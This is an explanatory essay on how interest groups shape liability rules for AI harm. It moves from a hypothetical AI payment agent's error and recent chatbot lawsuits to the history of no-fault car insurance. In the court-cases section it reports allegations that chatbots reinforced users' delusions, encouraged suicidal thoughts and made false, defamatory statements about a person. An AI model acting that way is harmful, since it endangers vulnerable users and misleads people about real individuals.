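# How Interest Groups Shape the Choice of AI Liability Rules

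## What liability rules could apply to AI, and who chooses among them?

When an AI system causes harm, the cost may fall on the person harmed, the business that put the system to use (the deployer), the company that built the underlying model (the developer), or an insurer. A liability regime is the set of rules that determines who pays, what the injured person must prove, how much they can recover and who hears the dispute. In the United States, most of these rules belong to tort, the body of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury for money. Several regimes could govern AI, and large sums depend on the choice. Developers, deployers, insurers, victims' families and the lawyers who represent injured people (the plaintiffs' bar) therefore all try to influence it, much as similar groups did in earlier fights over car crashes and medical errors.

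### One lost payment under different rules

Suppose a plumbing-supply firm with nine employees pays a bookkeeping company for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself rather than only answering questions. The bookkeeping company, the deployer, rents the agent's model from a developer. The agent, which has access to the firm's bank account, mistakes a forged invoice for a real one and sends $60,000 to a thief. The bank cannot recover the money, and nobody can find the thief. The next week, the firm loses an order that would have earned it $30,000 because it is short of cash.

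The customer's first recourse is its contract with the bookkeeping company, but that may not help much, because software contracts commonly limit what the seller owes to the fees the customer has paid. Its remaining option is a tort claim.

Under negligence, a defendant owes money only if it failed to take reasonable care. The firm would have to show what a careful bookkeeping company does, that this one did less, and that the lapse caused the loss. It might argue that no careful company lets an agent pay a new account without asking a human first. It could also sue the developer for releasing a model despite knowing that forged documents could fool it.

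The claim against the developer is harder to prove. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) explains that a trained model works from statistical patterns rather than instructions somebody wrote, that outsiders cannot easily see how it reached a result, and that its behaviour in unfamiliar situations is hard to predict. Using cases of physical harm, including ones involving cleaning robots and delivery drones, the paper argues that an expert would struggle to prove fault or defect even if the defendant handed over its documents, training data and logs. A payment agent leaves a record of what it read and did. That record would show that no human approved the transfer, which may be all the firm needs against the bookkeeping company, but it would not show why the model took the invoice for genuine.

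If the firm wins, it recovers $90,000, or less if the jury finds it partly to blame. Lawyers for injured people usually work for a contingency fee, a share of what the client recovers, often about a third, so the firm keeps about $60,000 before paying for expert witnesses. It may not find a lawyer, because a $30,000 fee is low for a case that needs a machine-learning expert. Most states also apply some form of the economic loss rule, under which a plaintiff who has lost only money, without bodily injury or property damage, usually has to sue in contract rather than in tort.

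Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused, even if it was careful. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that someone whom the law allows to run a risky activity for their own purposes should also bear the loss when the risk comes about. The firm would prove that the agent sent the money and that the loss followed, and would again recover $90,000, provided the rule covered purely financial harm. It would sue either the deployer or the developer, depending on which one the rule made liable. American judges have traditionally reserved strict liability for activities like blasting with explosives. Bookkeeping is very different, so a legislature would probably have to write such a rule.

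Product liability holds the makers and sellers of a product responsible for harm caused by a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings. Every copy of this agent would presumably have made the same mistake, so the firm would allege a design defect. In many states it would have to point to a reasonable alternative design, such as one that holds any payment to a new account until a person approves it. Taking care is in principle no defence, though comparing a design with its alternatives comes close to asking whether the designer was careful. The firm could sue the bookkeeping company as the seller and the developer as the maker of a component. But a court would first have to accept that the agent is a product, and the economic loss rule is strongest in product cases. If the same sort of error had made an insulin pump overdose a patient, the patient could bring a product claim that the firm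 probably could not.

Lawmakers can also keep any of these regimes but reduce what plaintiffs recover under it. A damages cap is a legal limit on what a court may award. Many caps cover only pain and suffering, and such a cap would not affect this firm, whose losses are all financial. A cap of $50,000 on the whole award would cut the firm's recovery by $40,000 and its lawyer's fee to under $17,000. The smaller fee may matter more, because it gives a lawyer even less reason to take the case. A safe harbour protects a defendant who meets stated conditions. If a statute protected any deployer that passed an annual audit, the firm would recover nothing from a bookkeeping company with a valid certificate, however the agent had behaved, so the lawsuit would be about the audit.

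A no-fault scheme pays injured people from insurance or a fund without proof of fault, usually in exchange for limits on their right to sue. Here the firm might file a claim with a fund that developers and deployers finance through a levy. It would have to prove that a covered agent made a payment nobody authorised, and how much went missing. The fund might pay 80% of the stolen sum, or $48,000, within a couple of months, and nothing for the lost order. A successful negligence suit would leave the firm with $60,000. On these made-up figures, suing would yield more on average only if the chance of winning were above 80%, before counting expert fees and delay.

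Such schemes differ in how much they restrict the right to sue. Many set a tort threshold, which is the severity of injury above which a victim may sue. The threshold can be a dollar amount or a verbal description. With a threshold of $250,000, this firm could not sue. An add-on scheme does not limit lawsuits, so the firm could take its $48,000 and sue for the remaining $42,000.

### Who makes the choice

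Judges choose liability rules first, because disputes reach them whether or not a legislature has passed a law. State courts make most tort law case by case, with later courts following earlier decisions. Federal judges also hear many tort disputes, typically when the parties come from different states, but they apply state tort law.

A state legislature can replace a judge-made rule with a statute if the governor does not veto it. State courts can still strike down the statute if it conflicts with the state's constitution. In about half the states, voters can propose and pass laws by ballot measure, without the legislature or the governor. Congress can write one rule for the whole country and displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. It does not have to replace the state law it displaces, so a federal law could bar state claims over AI payments and give the supply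 firm no other remedy.

Every committee, governor or court that a change must get past is a veto point, meaning it can stop the change alone. For federal bills in 2027, the president is one. According to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), the incoming majority plans to clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, but President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

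If no new law passes, the supply firm keeps whatever claim it had before, and a judge will decide it under the state's existing law of contract, negligence and product liability. Even an open federal effort against state AI regulation has so far left that law in place. Trump's December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* pointed out that the order does not address liability for harm from AI products. In *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), technology lawyer Lena Kempe expected courts to keep applying tort law to AI whatever the federal government did.

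So a group that blocks a liability bill keeps the rules judges have already made and accepts whatever rules they make next. How well this serves the group depends on the kind of harm. Existing law may offer the supply firm very little, because the contract terms and the economic loss rule limit what it can recover. But it may support a wrongful-death claim, possibly with punitive damages, by parents who blame a chatbot for their child's death. A developer that defeats every bill in every state still has to defend against such claims.

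### How courts were treating AI harm in late 2026

Those cases have supplied most of the law so far. In most of them, the parties dispute whether a chatbot is a product or a service. The maker of a service is generally liable only for carelessness, while the maker of a product can also be held strictly liable for defects. Courts have typically treated software as a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) called it unclear whether strict product liability applies to language models.

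The best-known ruling the other way came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused, in a decision Kempe called "a complete game-changer".

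The ruling was narrower than that suggests. The lawyer Gary Rinkerman quotes its reasoning in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026). The app counted as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The supply firm's claim would probably qualify, since a missing approval step is a feature of the software and not part of the model's output. Conway also let claims proceed against Google, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component, and the firm would need the same theory to hold its developer liable. But at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then allow recovery. The parties settled in January 2026 on largely undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Other courts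 are free to disagree with Conway.

The argument has since moved to cases against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge brought a dozen of them together before one court in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination doesn't decide who is right, but it lets families share the cost of experts and evidence, which would defeat the supply firm's case. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes relatives who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

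A related case is going ahead in federal court. Courthouse News reported that in April 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause it in favour of a similar state suit, and accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, but he wrote that federal courts frequently handle negligence and product liability questions about new technology, according to a passage quoted by the plaintiff's law firm, Hagens Berman.

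In Florida, OpenAI is contesting claims of both negligence and strict product liability. Plaintiffs there blame ChatGPT for helping the man accused of the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, and one family's complaint includes both claims. OpenAI responded to the negligence claim by arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026, it also argued that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

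Some claims do not depend on whether AI counts as a product. In July 2026 Google failed to get out of a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its AI had made about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). State attorneys general can also sue without waiting for a legislature. Florida's did so in June, and eight more followed on October 14. The main charge in the October suits against OpenAI is that it made false claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The complaints are mostly about physical harm, but they also mention financial harm, including from poor tax advice. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

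Section 230, a federal defence that AI companies might use, may also be weakening. The 1996 statute protects online services from liability as publishers of what other people post. Whether it covers text written by a company's own model is disputed, and Conway did not address the question. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, held in a social media case that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from suit. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who thinks the ruling is badly wrong, argued that the statute's real value was that it ended weak cases as early as possible. If he is right about the effect, an AI company that relies on Section 230 will spend more on each case, even when it wins.

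The same court ruled that month on a question closer to the supply firm's problem. It held that when an AI agent enters a computer system, a person, not the agent, is doing the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Masnick wrote in Techdirt that the hard part is working out which person. The ruling interprets a hacking statute and does not bind a state judge in a tort case. That judge would still have to choose among the firm that gave the agent its bank login, the bookkeeping company that sold the agent, and the developer whose model misread the invoice.

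## Why would organised groups decide a question that affects everyone?

Nearly everyone has a stake in the rule a judge or legislature picks for cases like the supply firm's, because anyone who uses a bank, a doctor or a car may one day depend on an AI system that makes a mistake. Yet very few will ever write to a legislator about it. Political economists usually explain this by looking at what each person stands to gain or lose, rather than at the total.

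### Small groups and large ones

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to advance it, although many social scientists had assumed they would. If a group wins a favourable law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing. In a large group, one person's contribution barely changes the odds, so a self-interested member keeps the money and hopes the others pay. The group may therefore fail to act even when its members agree completely on the goal and how to reach it. Olson thought groups could overcome this through coercion, such as compulsory union membership, or by offering a separate benefit that only contributors receive. He thought large lobbying organisations survive mostly because of the other things they do for their members, and that their political influence is a by-product.

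Small groups organise more easily because a member who would receive a large share of the gain may find it worthwhile to pay the whole cost of securing it. Even then, the group will usually spend less than would be best for its members as a whole.

People who would be hurt by limits on lawsuits are especially hard to organise. In *Lawyers, Lawsuits, and Legal Rights*, the political scientist Thomas Burke pointed out that these are mostly people who will want to sue in the future and don't yet know it. Most people who have already sued over an injury don't expect to sue again, so they have little reason to fight those limits. Their lawyers have more reason to, because they bring such cases for a living and contingency fees give them a share of the compensation in thousands of future cases. This makes plaintiffs' lawyers useful but imperfect allies for victims, since they also have reason to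 fight a reform that would pay victims more and lawyers less.

The history of their main national association fits Olson's account fairly well. It began in 1946 and became a place for lawyers to share courtroom techniques and information about cases. According to Burke, it had no Washington office until 1972 and began lobbying seriously only when Congress seemed about to pass a no-fault law for car accidents. By 1999 it had 56,000 members and a lobbying budget of nearly $2.4 million.

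### Ten million motorists against two thousand lawyers

Suppose a state is considering a no-fault bill for car crashes. The bill would save 10 million motorists $20 a year each, or $200 million. It would cost 2,000 lawyers $30,000 a year each, or $60 million. The savings would exceed the losses by $140 million a year, so the state could compensate the lawyers in full and still leave every motorist $14 a year better off.

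Suppose a motorist could spend an evening writing a letter that would raise the bill's chance of passing by one in a million. The letter would be worth $200 a year to motorists as a group but only two thousandths of a cent to her, so she has no financial reason even to find out what the bill does. A lawyer facing a $30,000 loss will read the bill, call the legislator and remember how the legislator voted.

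The lawyers have a free-rider problem too. If a $1,000 donation raises the chance of killing the bill by one in a thousand, the donor can expect $30 a year in return. Two thousand such donations would raise $2 million to protect $60 million a year, which is a bargain for the group even though each donation is a poor deal for the donor. An association that lawyers already belong to for other reasons can solve this problem by adding the money to their dues. Motorists could match the $2 million with 20 cents each if someone could collect it. A motoring club might be able to, though its members probably joined for the roadside help.

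So the legislator hears from people who will lose a lot but not from those who will gain a little. The lawyers' loss is also easier to believe in than the savings from replacing lawsuits. Burke notes that these savings are hard to prove in advance, so opponents can always argue that people will never get the $20.

The side with the smaller total stake does not have to win. If the saving were $400, motorists would notice it when they renewed their policies, and a candidate could campaign on it. Insurers that expected to profit could also support the motorists with money and lobbyists, though their support was not enough to pass no-fault in California.

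### Regulation as something groups compete for

Olson explained who organises. In his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, George Stigler asked what organised groups then get from government. An industry can profit from each of the state's powers to take money, forbid people to compete and fix prices. In return, it can supply the votes and resources that political parties need. Stigler concluded that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Voters put up with this because each favour costs them too little to be worth the time it takes to learn about it. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries faces determined opposition from all ten, and other voters are too mildly grateful to sustain the politician's career.

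A damages cap or a safe harbour fits Stigler's analysis because it takes nothing from the treasury, and most of the people who will bear the cost don't know it yet. Stigler also explained that industries often prefer rules to cash because they would have to share a subsidy with every new firm that entered the market. A safe harbour that depends on an expensive audit could protect established AI companies from newcomers as well as from plaintiffs. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples of this effect from Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist. Large drug companies can handle the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far better than small innovators can, and the 2010 bank rules led many smaller banks to exit.

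In 1976, Peltzman revised the theory of regulation to account for consumers' opposition. In his model, a politician sets a price to maximise political support, which falls as the price rises and grows with the industry's profit. The politician stops raising the price when the support lost among consumers equals the support gained from the extra profit. This price is below the one that would maximise profit, because near the maximum another cent adds almost nothing to profit but still loses consumer support. If the same reasoning holds for liability, defendants should usually win a cap on liability rather than complete immunity, and the cap should be somewhat higher than they asked for.

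Stigler's evidence was mixed. He expected states in the early 1930s to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were good. All three predictions held, and the three factors accounted for about half the variation among states in weight limits for four-wheeled trucks. His evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. He expected states to license an occupation sooner if it was larger or more concentrated in cities. Only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, though all nine were in the expected direction.

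Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, called the economists' version of this theory the most promising one available but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket said more bluntly that Stigler overclaimed. One of his own examples was the federal airline regulator, which had not let in a new trunk carrier since 1938. Within a decade, this example became evidence against his theory, because Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 even though the protected carriers were few and the passengers many.

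### Where liability rules fall in Wilson's grid

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the economists had generalised from one kind of case. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students in the late 1970s to study how federal agencies set and enforced their rules, then used the results to develop a theory about who gains and who bears the costs. Costs and benefits can each fall heavily on a few people or lightly on many, which gives four kinds of politics. Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a teaching slide, lists river and harbour projects as client politics, the kind Stigler had described, and closing tax loopholes as entrepreneurial politics, where many people gain a little at the expense of a few.

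| Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's term | A liability rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few, a lot each | Many, a little each | Client politics | A safe harbour for AI developers, at the expense of people they have not yet harmed |
| Many, a little each | A few, a lot each | Entrepreneurial politics | No-fault car insurance, at the expense of lawyers |
| A few, a lot each | A few, a lot each | Interest-group politics | A cap on malpractice damages, with doctors and insurers against plaintiffs' lawyers |
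| Many, a little each | Many, a little each | Majoritarian politics | A tax-funded scheme that pays anyone who has an accident |

Entrepreneurial politics is named after the politician, journalist or campaigner who has to act for beneficiaries, such as motorists, who won't act for themselves. The beneficiaries lose if nobody takes on that role.

The placements in the table are less stable than they look. A safe harbour for developers stops being client politics once plaintiffs' lawyers notice it, and they watch for such proposals. Strict liability for developers might benefit anyone, as in entrepreneurial politics, but it would benefit those lawyers a great deal, so the fight would probably look more like the one over malpractice caps. In American liability disputes, the plaintiffs' bar usually turns a diffuse interest into a concentrated one, except when a reform would help victims but hurt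 their lawyers.

### Discouraging lawsuits or replacing them

Burke draws a related distinction between reforms that discourage lawsuits and reforms that replace them. A cap on damages discourages lawsuits by limiting what plaintiffs can win. Because it clearly moves money from plaintiffs to defendants, the two sides line up much as they would in court. Republicans, businesses and doctors usually support such reforms, while Democrats and plaintiffs' lawyers usually oppose them.

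A no-fault scheme replaces the lawsuit, which can set the interests of victims and defendants against those of their lawyers. Burke reports that studies of injury litigation commonly find that about half the money goes to the cost of the process. At that rate, a defendant who spends $100 delivers $50 to the victim. A no-fault fund that spent only 20% on administration could charge the defendant $75 and pay the victim $60. The victim and the defendant would both be better off, but their lawyers would lose most of their income from the case.

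Deals like this are rarer than the potential savings would suggest. The two sides have usually spent years fighting each other, and somebody has to persuade them to support a complicated scheme whose effects neither can check beforehand. Burke found that the prospect of lower overhead did little to rally them, because each side cares about the total it pays or receives, and a new scheme might change that by more than it saves on lawyers. Reducing uncertainty was a better selling point, because defendants wanted to know what they would owe and victims wanted to know that they would be paid.

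It also matters whether anyone can speak for the victims. Unions could speak for injured workers, and a parents' group spoke for children injured by vaccines, but people hurt in car crashes have no such organisation. The trial lawyers' association stayed out of the vaccine debate, partly because it did not want to publicly oppose the families it was supposed to help.

### Why reformers who distrust government choose courts

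Burke attributes the United States' heavy reliance on lawsuits partly to lawyers' lobbying, but he puts more weight on the Constitution, which divides power among Congress, the president, the courts and the states.

A member of Congress who wants to compensate people harmed by a product could create an agency to do it, but the next president might appoint a director who dislikes the programme, and a later Congress might cut its budget. This risk is greatest when different parties control Congress and the presidency, because each has reason to fear what the other will do with the agency. A right to sue is safer because it leaves enforcement to thousands of judges and juries, some of whom will always be sympathetic, and removing it takes a new law that must get past every veto point. It also costs the treasury almost nothing, since the litigants pay for the lawsuits. Federal courts can also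 give state and local governments orders that a federal agency often cannot.

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 is useful evidence because lawyers' associations were mostly uninvolved in it. Disability activists still wanted rights they could enforce in court, because they had had poor experiences with agencies. If Burke is right, supporters of a compensation fund for AI harm would have to defeat the trial lawyers and also convince victims' advocates to trust whoever ran the fund under the next president.

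Burke says the incentive disappears when a programme's supporters feel they can rely on the agency, as the nuclear industry did for many years when it dominated its own regulation.

### How an early choice becomes hard to undo

Interests also change in response to the rules. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, argued that political choices often reinforce themselves, so a small early event can have large consequences and a course once taken can be almost impossible to reverse.

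A standard way to picture this is an urn with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, then repeats the process. After the first draw, one colour makes up two thirds of the urn. The hundredth draw changes each colour's share by less than one percentage point. Every final mix is equally likely at the start, but the mix soon settles where the early draws pushed it.

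Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) lists four reasons Pierson gave for thinking that politics behaves like the urn: politics depends on collective action, it is dense with institutions, winners can use public authority to increase their power, and politics is so complex that people struggle to see what is working.

Car accidents show how these factors could combine. A state starts with lawsuits over fault, perhaps only because its judges already had that rule. Lawyers then build practices around crashes, and insurers train staff to argue about blame. The lawyers form an association, which is hard to start but much easier to keep going. The association helps elect friendly legislators, who pass laws that make suing more rewarding, and this attracts more lawyers. By the time somebody proposes a no-fault system, many people would have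 to change jobs if it were adopted, and there is no local evidence that it works.

The same process would protect a no-fault scheme once it had its own administrators and beneficiaries. So a rule's survival does not show that powerful groups chose it. A better test is to compare states that have similar lobbies but started with different rules, and see whether their rules stay different.

### Racing a lobby that is still growing

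An AI liability law would come while the AI industry, one of the main interest groups, is still forming. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes policymakers as in a race with the industry. They don't yet know which rules are best, and they can learn most of what they need only by watching people use the technology. But wider use also gives the industry more money, employees and allies, which it can turn into political power. Waiting therefore improves a policymaker's knowledge but reduces her ability to act on it. If she needs six years to work out the right rule and the industry can block her after four, she can't impose it.

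Callander, a political economist at Stanford, makes this argument without equations or data. His warning example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor of the 2024 American election cycle. The small-drone industry also turned to politics while it was young. In *Policy Learning in Nascent Industries’ Venue Shifting*, Yue and Wang (2023) studied the years 2013 to 2019, when uncertainty over who could regulate drones gave trade associations an opportunity to lobby states to override local rules.

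Callander says an industry's political power depends on how many votes it can deliver and where, how much the public likes it, and how much money it has, so power does not track market value exactly. To limit the AI industry's power, he suggests that legislators could give authority over AI to an independent agency before the lobby matures, though the industry might capture the agency. Or they could keep the richest AI firms separate from those with the most jobs and public goodwill, so that no single lobby has all three.

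Callander's model fits liability awkwardly. In the model, the industry wins if no law passes, but AI companies would still face lawsuits like the ones against OpenAI. To escape those lawsuits, they have to get their own statute past the veto points, against the opposition of a plaintiffs' bar that organised decades ago. The race may therefore be over whether the industry becomes strong enough to pass a protective law, which is harder than blocking someone else's.

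### What would count against these explanations

These theories are useful only if some results could contradict them. Concluding that whoever gained from a law must have been better organised does not test them, because the same can be said of any law. Melnick, a political scientist, notes that Olson's logic implies lawmakers will systematically neglect clean air, since each person who breathes it gains a little and a few companies pay a lot. Yet in the early 1970s Congress passed a series of strict environmental statutes and let private citizens sue to enforce many of them. Wilson's idea of entrepreneurs can explain this, but only if factors other than organisation also matter.

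Ideology is one rival explanation. Burke examined 20 votes on litigation in the House of Representatives in 1995 and 1996, leaving out those where the parties voted as near-solid blocs. Democrats took the side favouring lawsuits 67% of the time and Republicans 17%. The most liberal fifth of members did so 82% of the time and the most conservative fifth 15%. After he controlled for party, voting record and constituents, being a lawyer added only about four points, too little to change any of the 20 results. This is evidence against the idea that lawyers in Congress protect their profession. It is weaker evidence against lobbying, because plaintiffs' lawyers give heavily to Democrats and business groups are mostly on the other side. The case for ideology would be stronger if legislators kept to their party's position on lawsuits when their own donors wanted the opposite.

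Public opinion might also matter more than Olson and Stigler allowed. In the California no-fault fight, opponents did best with the argument that bad drivers should pay for their mistakes, which has nothing to do with anyone's $20. If voters reject no-fault because it seems to let wrongdoers off, lawyers may be paying to advertise what voters already believe. One way to check is to see whether voters still rejected no-fault in places where lawyers were weak or absent.

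Rising costs may also lead legislatures to change liability rules. In the mid-1980s liability insurance premiums rose quickly across the country, and playgrounds and day-care centres reportedly closed because they couldn't afford cover. Burke reports that 41 of the 46 state legislatures that met in 1986 passed some kind of limit on injury lawsuits. The balance of power between doctors, insurers and lawyers cannot have shifted that much in so many states at once, so lobbying strength alone does not explain the timing. It may still explain what the legislatures passed. If costs alone explained the reforms, the states with the steepest increases would have acted first, whichever lobby was strongest there, and would have picked the reform that saved the most money even when that lobby opposed it.

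## Why did some states adopt no-fault car insurance and others refuse?

In 1970, Massachusetts became the first state to adopt no-fault car insurance. Its insurance rates were "annoyingly high", according to Sugarman (1998) in *Quebec's Comprehensive Auto No-Fault Scheme*. But California repeatedly rejected no-fault plans, though its premiums in the late 1980s were the fourth highest in the country and about 40% above the average.

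### Two law professors and a state legislator

The idea was decades old by then. In 1925 a judge named Robert Marx proposed paying crash victims much as workers' compensation paid injured employees, and in 1932 a Columbia University commission recommended fixed benefits for each type of injury. Insurers and bar associations attacked the commission's report. Four states considered the idea and none adopted it, though the Canadian province of Saskatchewan did in 1946.

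Two law professors, Robert Keeton and Jeffrey O'Connell, revived the idea of no-fault car insurance in their 1965 book *Basic Protection for the Traffic Victim*. They argued that many victims got nothing from lawsuits, and that the worst injured usually recovered only a fraction of their losses. People with minor injuries sometimes got too much, because insurers preferred settling small claims to fighting them. Burke quotes their complaint that the system gave victims "too little, too late, unfairly allocated, at wasteful cost".

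No-fault insurance changes whose insurer pays. Under ordinary liability insurance, an injured driver claims from the other driver's insurer and must show that the other driver was to blame. Under no-fault, she claims from her own insurer, which covers her medical bills and lost wages regardless of who caused the crash. In return, she gives up compensation for pain and suffering unless her injury is serious.

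Suppose two drivers collide, only one was careless, and each has $6,000 in medical bills and lost wages. Under the fault system, the careful driver might get $6,000 for those losses and $12,000 for pain and suffering, while the careless driver gets nothing. Insurers pay $18,000, and the careful driver keeps $12,000 after paying a lawyer a third. Under no-fault, each driver gets $6,000, so insurers pay $12,000. The careful driver ends up with $6,000 less than under the fault system, and the lawyer loses the $6,000 fee.

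Michael Dukakis, a Massachusetts state legislator who had studied under Keeton and handled accident cases himself, sponsored the plan. In 1970 he got a more modest version through the legislature, although both the trial lawyers and the insurance industry opposed it. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which the best-organised group wins, but it fits Wilson's idea that a politician can act for people who won't organise.

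Dukakis may also have been lucky in his timing. Trial lawyers had barely begun to lobby nationally, and California's association mostly ran workshops and newsletters until a malpractice law passed over its objections in 1975. By 1976, 24 states had some kind of no-fault law, so many of these laws passed while trial lawyers were still inexperienced lobbyists. But their inexperience did not guarantee that a no-fault bill would pass, since California's legislature rejected several in the 1970s.

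Then no other state adopted no-fault for a quarter of a century, and a few repealed their laws, partly because costs had risen. *An Alternative Explanation for No-Fault's Demise* notes that within a decade people went from calling no-fault inevitable to lamenting its demise.

### Who was on each side

Policy experts and politicians in both parties supported no-fault. Consumer groups and some unions also backed it, mainly at the national level. These groups came closest to representing crash victims.

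Insurers came to support no-fault after Massachusetts adopted it, because it made their costs more predictable by removing many large awards for pain and suffering. One trade group, the American Insurance Association, proposed abolishing injury suits between motorists. But the industry never fully agreed. In California, companies that already did business in no-fault states were more supportive than those that operated only in California. Small specialist insurers feared that large companies would drive them out of business under no-fault. State Farm worried that lawyers would get around the proposed limits on suing. Sugarman adds that some insurers disliked any plan that would reduce the premiums they collected, even if it was easier to run.

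Plaintiffs' lawyers had no doubts about opposing no-fault insurance. Car accidents produced about three quarters of all lawyers' fees in personal injury cases, so a strict no-fault law threatened most of their income, whereas insurers could make money under either system.

The lawyers' most valuable ally was Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate who became famous in the 1960s by campaigning against unsafe cars. Nader thought abolishing payment for pain and suffering was dehumanising. Critics pointed out that trial lawyers gave money to some organisations he had founded, but Sugarman, who supports no-fault, thought most close observers believed Nader was sincere. He suggested that Nader's faith in lawsuits came partly from his successful suit against General Motors. That faith makes more sense for defective products, where a lawsuit may expose a company's misconduct, than for ordinary crashes,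 where the defendant is usually another driver.

### Laws that kept the lawsuits

Many legislatures settled for something weaker than Keeton and O'Connell had proposed, so the number of states counted as adopting no-fault depends on the definition. Burke's figure of 24 includes add-on laws, which don't limit lawsuits. Collins reported in *No fault tug-of-war* (1979) that all 50 states had considered no-fault since 1967 but only 16 had approved it. That count probably leaves out add-on laws. According to Engstrom (2011) in *Sunlight and Settlement Mills*, no state has ever enacted pure no-fault, which would end injury suits between motorists.

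States have also switched types. Around 2000, Burke counted ten states with add-on laws, seven with a dollar threshold for suing, three with a verbal threshold (Florida, Michigan and New York) and three that let drivers choose between no-fault and traditional insurance (Kentucky, New Jersey and Pennsylvania). A 2010 count by the research organisation RAND, republished in Colodny Fass' *RAND Study*, found 29 states with traditional fault-based insurance and three with a choice, leaving 18 with other types.

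Add-on laws were a poor deal for motorists. In the example above, insurers would pay each driver $6,000 and still owe the careful one $12,000 for pain and suffering, for a total of $24,000, a third more than the fault system would have cost. Sugarman explains that the no-fault payments also made some victims less willing to settle early, because their bills were already covered. But an add-on law let legislators say they had passed no-fault, and it let lawyers keep their cases. Sugarman thinks lawmakers were also protecting people with modest injuries who could blame an insured driver, because those people did well under the old rules.

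Dollar thresholds were a real compromise, although drivers could get around them by seeking more treatment. In a state with a $2,000 threshold, a driver with $1,700 of medical treatment cannot sue for pain and suffering, but three more $100 visits to a physiotherapist would let her. Still, Hammitt and Rolph (1985), in *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, used insurance claims data to estimate that even modest thresholds halved the number of successful tort claimants. This suggests that low thresholds were not the sham that supporters of strict no-fault considered them. Lawyers presumably lost less than half their income, because a threshold removes the smallest claims first. Each side got part of what it wanted, which is close to what Peltzman's model would predict.

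In Sugarman's view, only Michigan and New York went much further, and even there the courts still handled claims for the worst injuries. About half of what a Michigan driver paid for injury cover still went to liability insurance.

### Two attempts in Congress

In the mid-1970s, Congress considered a federal no-fault law, which could have spared supporters a separate fight in every state. Trial lawyers built a lobby in response, and it helped defeat the bill. Burke reports that the state affiliates of the trial lawyers' association also had a powerful effect on the battles over state laws. The failed federal bill may therefore have made no-fault harder to pass in the states.

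O'Connell later proposed a "choice" plan, which let each motorist take cheaper no-fault insurance or keep much the same right to sue as before. He thought lawyers would find it harder to attack a voluntary plan, and he expected most people to pick the cheaper policy. After lawyers blocked the plan in state legislatures, he took it to Congress, where Republicans, who depended less on lawyers' donations, had gained power.

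Members of both parties introduced choice bills in the House and Senate in 1999. According to RAND's *How Would a "Choice" Auto Insurance Plan Affect the Insurance Costs*, the bills would have set up the plan in every state but let any state reject it. Lawyers who normally needed only one friendly committee to stop no-fault would instead have had to get a state to reject it. Neither bill passed Congress.

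### What statistics can and can't settle

Little statistical work examines why some states adopted no-fault and others didn't. Harrington's 1994 study of the laws of the early 1970s is an important exception, according to *What Drives Tort Reform Legislation?*, which looks at liability reforms more broadly. That paper uses a hazard model, which estimates how likely a state that has not yet passed a reform is to pass one in a given year. The model accounts for the size of interest groups, the amount and cost of litigation, political institutions, the economy and whether nearby states have already acted.

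The method suits no-fault well, but there is little data. Twenty-four states adopted no-fault within about six years, and the possible causes tend to occur together. A crowded state with many crashes will have both high premiums and many injury lawyers. If such states adopted no-fault more often, it would look as though lawyers had encouraged it. Counting every law as an adoption would also mislead, because an add-on law may be a victory for the lawyers rather than a defeat. Individual fights are more informative, and California had several.

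### Five ballot measures in California

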